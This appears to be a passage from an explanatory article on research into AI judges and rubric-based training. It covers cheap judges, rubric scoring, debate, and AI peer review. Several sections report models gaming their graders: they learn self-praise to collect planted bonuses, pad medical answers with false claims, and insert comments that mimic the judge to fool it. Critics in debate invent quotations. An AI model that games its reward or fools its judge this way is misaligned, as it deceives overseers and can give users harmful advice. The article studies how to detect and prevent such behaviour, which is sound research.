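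|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Cheap judge with a rubric based on the expert's critiques | 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Cheap judge trained on the expert's critiques | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

*Share of the possible gain that each method recovered, at best.*

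The tenfold saving with no loss of quality therefore applies only to the research plans. Even there, the successful version that used fewer expert gradings started with 3,000 and added 1,500 every 250 steps. If a human expert spent ten minutes grading each plan, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours.

The expert's written critiques seem to have been essential. When Ye and Benton trained a story judge to predict only the expert's scores, the writer learned to exploit it within 200 steps, and did so again after every update. A judge trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. A score of 62 doesn't show whether the expert disliked the plot or the prose, so a judge can learn to predict scores from irrelevant features that happen to be common in good stories. It can learn what to look for from a critique that points out a hole in the plot. But the judge trained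 only on scores also didn't write a critique before scoring, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the expert's comments from the benefit of having the judge reason first.

### Agreement with a model

The expert in this study was an AI model, so the results show how well a judge that is cheaper to run can stand in for Claude Opus. They don't show that the stories or plans got better. Opus 4.1 was instructed to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings, and a writer could gain many points by avoiding them. Even when the expert graded everything, long training eventually made the writer's outputs too similar, and Ye and Benton had to decide when to stop. This suggests that the expert's score was also an incomplete guide.

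Using a model as the expert made the experiment possible, since no human expert would have graded a hundred thousand stories. The natural next check for the stories would be to have people read them without knowing which version they were reading. Researchers could go further with the plans and run some of them, because each had to describe about a week's work. In the Stanford studies of research ideas, expert ratings of AI ideas fell sharply once people had carried the ideas out, so a plan's score on paper may be a poor guide to what researchers would learn from running it.

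### How a rubric turns an opinion into a score

Developers often give an AI judge a rubric instead of asking it for one overall impression. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a young child's fever. The rubric below is invented, but it uses the scoring method from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The judge decides whether each statement in the rubric is true of the chatbot's answer. Statements with positive weights earn points if true, and those with negative weights earn points if false.

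| Statement | Weight | True of the answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| States what temperature counts as a fever | 3 | No | 0 |
| Recommends giving fluids | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 | No | 4 |

The score is the points earned divided by the total of the weights, ignoring minus signs:

(5 + 0 + 2 + 4) / (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 11/14 ≈ 0.79

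The answer could reach a perfect score by adding a temperature, even a wrong one if the judge checks only that a temperature is present. It would also keep that score if it recommended a dangerous dose of some other medicine, because the rubric doesn't cover doses.

A good rubric needs some expert work first. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) developed a rubric for a system that rewrites people's questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The explanations became four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the meaning of the question, and an AI judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Before training, the researchers compared the judge's scores with expert grades they had set aside. They also combined the rubric with an empirical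 check on whether the search found documents containing the answer.

Partial credit also helps a model learn. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a test, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the model will learn nothing from training that compares them. A rubric that gives partial credit can still reward the attempt that came closest.

### How models game a rubric

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness in an AI judge to see how a model would exploit it. The judge graded answers against a rubric but added 0.5 if the answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They recorded the score without this bonus separately, so they could see when it stopped rising with the reward.

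Researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions or on following instructions, using an AI judge with one planted weakness at a time. The model learned to exploit the weakness in six of the eight combinations of task and weakness. On HealthBench, a medical test, it scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge. After training with the judge that rewarded self-praise, it scored 36.1, lower than before training.

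A judge's weakness can stay hidden through hundreds of steps of apparently healthy training. The model began to exploit a bonus for kindly blessings in medical answers at about step 68, but the bonus for self-praise only at about step 460. Early in training, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad ones, so rewarding good answers held self-praise back for a while.

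A second AI judge didn't always reveal the problem. After training on instructions, the self-praising model scored 23.7 on a test that a program can mark, compared with 33.3 for the model trained with the ordinary judge. But on Arena-Hard, where another AI model compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the other 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also rewards the habits the self-praising model had learned. An audit by a model that rewards similar habits may miss the same errors.

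They also built an AI agent that looks for the start of reward hacking by comparing early and late answers. It found all six cases, on average within 20 steps of the reference point. Unlike the monitors in Moya and colleagues' proof, it could recognise that self-praise doesn't improve medical advice. Its task was easier than a real monitor's because each run contained only one planted weakness.

Mahmoud and colleagues found similar problems without planting anything. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge, then had three leading models regrade the answers with the same rubrics. They looked at the criteria each judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share of these that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The most common mistake was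 accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

The rubrics were still flawed when a better judge applied them. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training raised completeness by about one point on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The judges without a rubric were also AI models and may have had their own biases, such as favoring short answers, but a bias like that can't easily explain a rise in false claims.

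*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template can't reliably earn every point. This could make the rubric harder to game, but it can't penalise faults the rubric doesn't cover.

### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

Developers usually test an AI judge by checking how often it picks the same answer as people. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can agree with people for poor reasons. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a limit of 100, which the human expert took to mean characters. The expert preferred the second of two answers because the first never named the product, went over the limit and used unsuitable hashtags, although the second left out the "in advance"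 message. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second answer and gave three of the expert's four points. The smaller o3-mini chose it for its emojis, clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

Both models got full marks for their verdict. But a writing model trained with o3-mini as its judge could earn the same approval by adding the heading and ignoring the limit.

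To measure the difference, Wang, Liu and colleagues split experts' explanations into separate reasons and counted how many of them a model also gave. Even the best of 19 models matched only about 40%. They then trained judges in two ways. One got a reward for the right verdict alone, and the other got

reward = match with the expert's reasons × verdict

where the verdict counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Good reasons therefore earned nothing without the right verdict. When they rewarded reasons alone, the judge's verdicts stopped following from its own reasons.

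| | Before training | Verdicts rewarded | Verdicts and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with experts' reasons, mixed tasks | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Match with annotators' reasons, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that only praised one answer | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

The two methods produced about equally good verdicts during training, so someone checking only the verdicts would not have noticed that one judge's reasons were getting worse. The judge rewarded for both verdicts and reasons scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a separate test of judges on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, compared with 75.7% for the other judge. Each judge was then used to train a writer. The writer trained with the first judge scored 69% on creative writing and the other writer scored 62%, though another AI model graded the stories.

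A model that matches an expert's reasons didn't necessarily use them to reach its verdict, since it can learn which reasons experts tend to list. It may also have good reasons of its own that the expert didn't mention. The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but nothing in the results suggests an intention to deceive. The gain on JudgeBench is the best evidence that the training improved judgement as well as explanations, because that benchmark's questions have correct answers.

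### Debate as a check on the judge

Another way to strengthen a weak judge is to add a critic that points out mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The problems had an answer key, but the researchers used it only to measure the results, not for training.

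Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments written to look like the judge's, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
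|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). Keeping accuracy from falling as training continues is probably more useful than the 2.1-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

Debate could also be gamed. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 50 to 150 words. The limit keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge, but also from fully explaining a subtle mistake. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage, although the solver also learned to write in capital letters and make accusations. Even against a misleading critic, solving the problem correctly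 was apparently still the easier way for the solver to win.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without any training. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known technologies, and non-experts tried to pick the true one. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. Talking with a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either claim, made no clear difference (51% before and 49% after).

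Results with AI judges were mixed. In one version, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. People's final accuracy was 58%, only a little better than guessing between two claims. Both studies needed questions with known answers to measure accuracy, so they can't show whether debate helps with a moral argument.

### AI comments on people's work

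AI systems also judge work for the people who wrote it. In the online comment *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks*, someone who had found AI feedback useful on a complex philosophical piece says this probably doesn't show that AI can do well on tasks that are hard to check. A person's reaction to feedback is complicated but easy to observe, so a model can learn to produce suggestions that seem reasonable. It is much harder to observe whether those suggestions help the piece's readers form better views. Suggestions that seem reasonable probably do help readers to some extent, but the commenter points out that the advice would look just as impressive if the link were weak.

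Scientists' assessments of AI reviews are more careful than first reactions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the papers' official reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

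The comparison gave the AI some advantages. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms and asked for supporting quotations. The human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms, and the reviewers didn't know that anyone would grade each criticism separately. A reviewer who adds several minor points lowers their average score without making the review less useful. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human. Pairs of AI reviewers also shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of people, so a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than a second person.

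Planting errors in papers makes it possible to test AI reviewers without relying on anyone's opinion of their reviews. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted necessary information. The study didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything, and real papers may contain other kinds of error.

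*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a survey conducted after the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence provided AI reviews of its submissions. The survey's 5,834 responses rated the AI reviews above human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This shows that authors and reviewers liked the AI reviews, but not that the conference chose better papers.

Two randomised trials looked at what people did with the feedback. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 31,000 draft papers and emailed AI comments on about half of them to their authors. Authors who got the comments posted 12.55% more revisions in the following month, a small absolute increase from about 0.040 to 0.045 revisions per paper. The other authors received no email, so a simple reminder might have had some of the same effect. The main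 result also doesn't measure whether the revisions improved the papers.

The second trial did measure quality. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied 1,366 essays by 354 students. Some students got feedback from teaching assistants alone, and others from teaching assistants who could accept, edit or reject an AI's suggestions. The second group's revised essays were better by half a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring an outcome, although essay quality is still a judgement. Because the teaching assistants could discard bad suggestions, the trial doesn't show how students would do with the AI alone.

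### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

The online comment is part of a wider dispute over whether the skill models gain from RLVR carries over to essays and strategy. RLVR can improve a model's mathematics and programming at great scale, and if that skill does carry over, the lack of an answer key for essays and strategy will matter less. A model's useful comments on a philosophical essay are weak evidence of this, because companies also train models directly on people's reactions, which could explain why the comments are useful.

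The reviews of scientific papers are stronger evidence for carry-over. Judging whether a flaw matters has no answer key, and scientists rated GPT-5.2 highly at it. But Kim and colleagues had no version of the model without training on checkable tasks to compare it with, so they couldn't tell whether that training produced the skill. Chandak and colleagues compared a forecasting model before and after training on resolved questions. Its long-term forecasts became more consistent, but the experiment couldn't measure whether they were right.

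In other results, improvement at one task did not carry over to others. When Wang, Hao and colleagues trained their small model to follow instructions, using the judge without a planted weakness, its score on the test that a program can mark rose from 31.7 to 33.3. Its score fell from 4.5 to 4.4 on a writing test and from 10.3 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard. However, they weren't studying whether skills carry over. AI judges also supplied the training reward and graded the writing, and larger models may behave differently.

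Wang, Liu and colleagues trained AI judges by rewarding their reasons on a mixture of conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. This improved the match with people's reasons by 12 points on those tasks, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing. Rewarding only the verdicts, which are easier to check, made the reasons worse on both. The study could measure agreement with people's reasons, but could not measure whether those people were right about the stories.

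For Kenton and colleagues, the most important open question about their method is whether debate's benefits extend to work that nobody can mark. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same training, add RLVR on mathematics to only one, and compare how many planted errors each finds in papers or essays. This would isolate the effect of the mathematics training. The experiment would work for errors such as a false statistic or a contradiction between two steps of the bakery owner's moral argument. But researchers couldn't plant a wrong conclusion about whether to replace the two employees without first agreeing on the right one.
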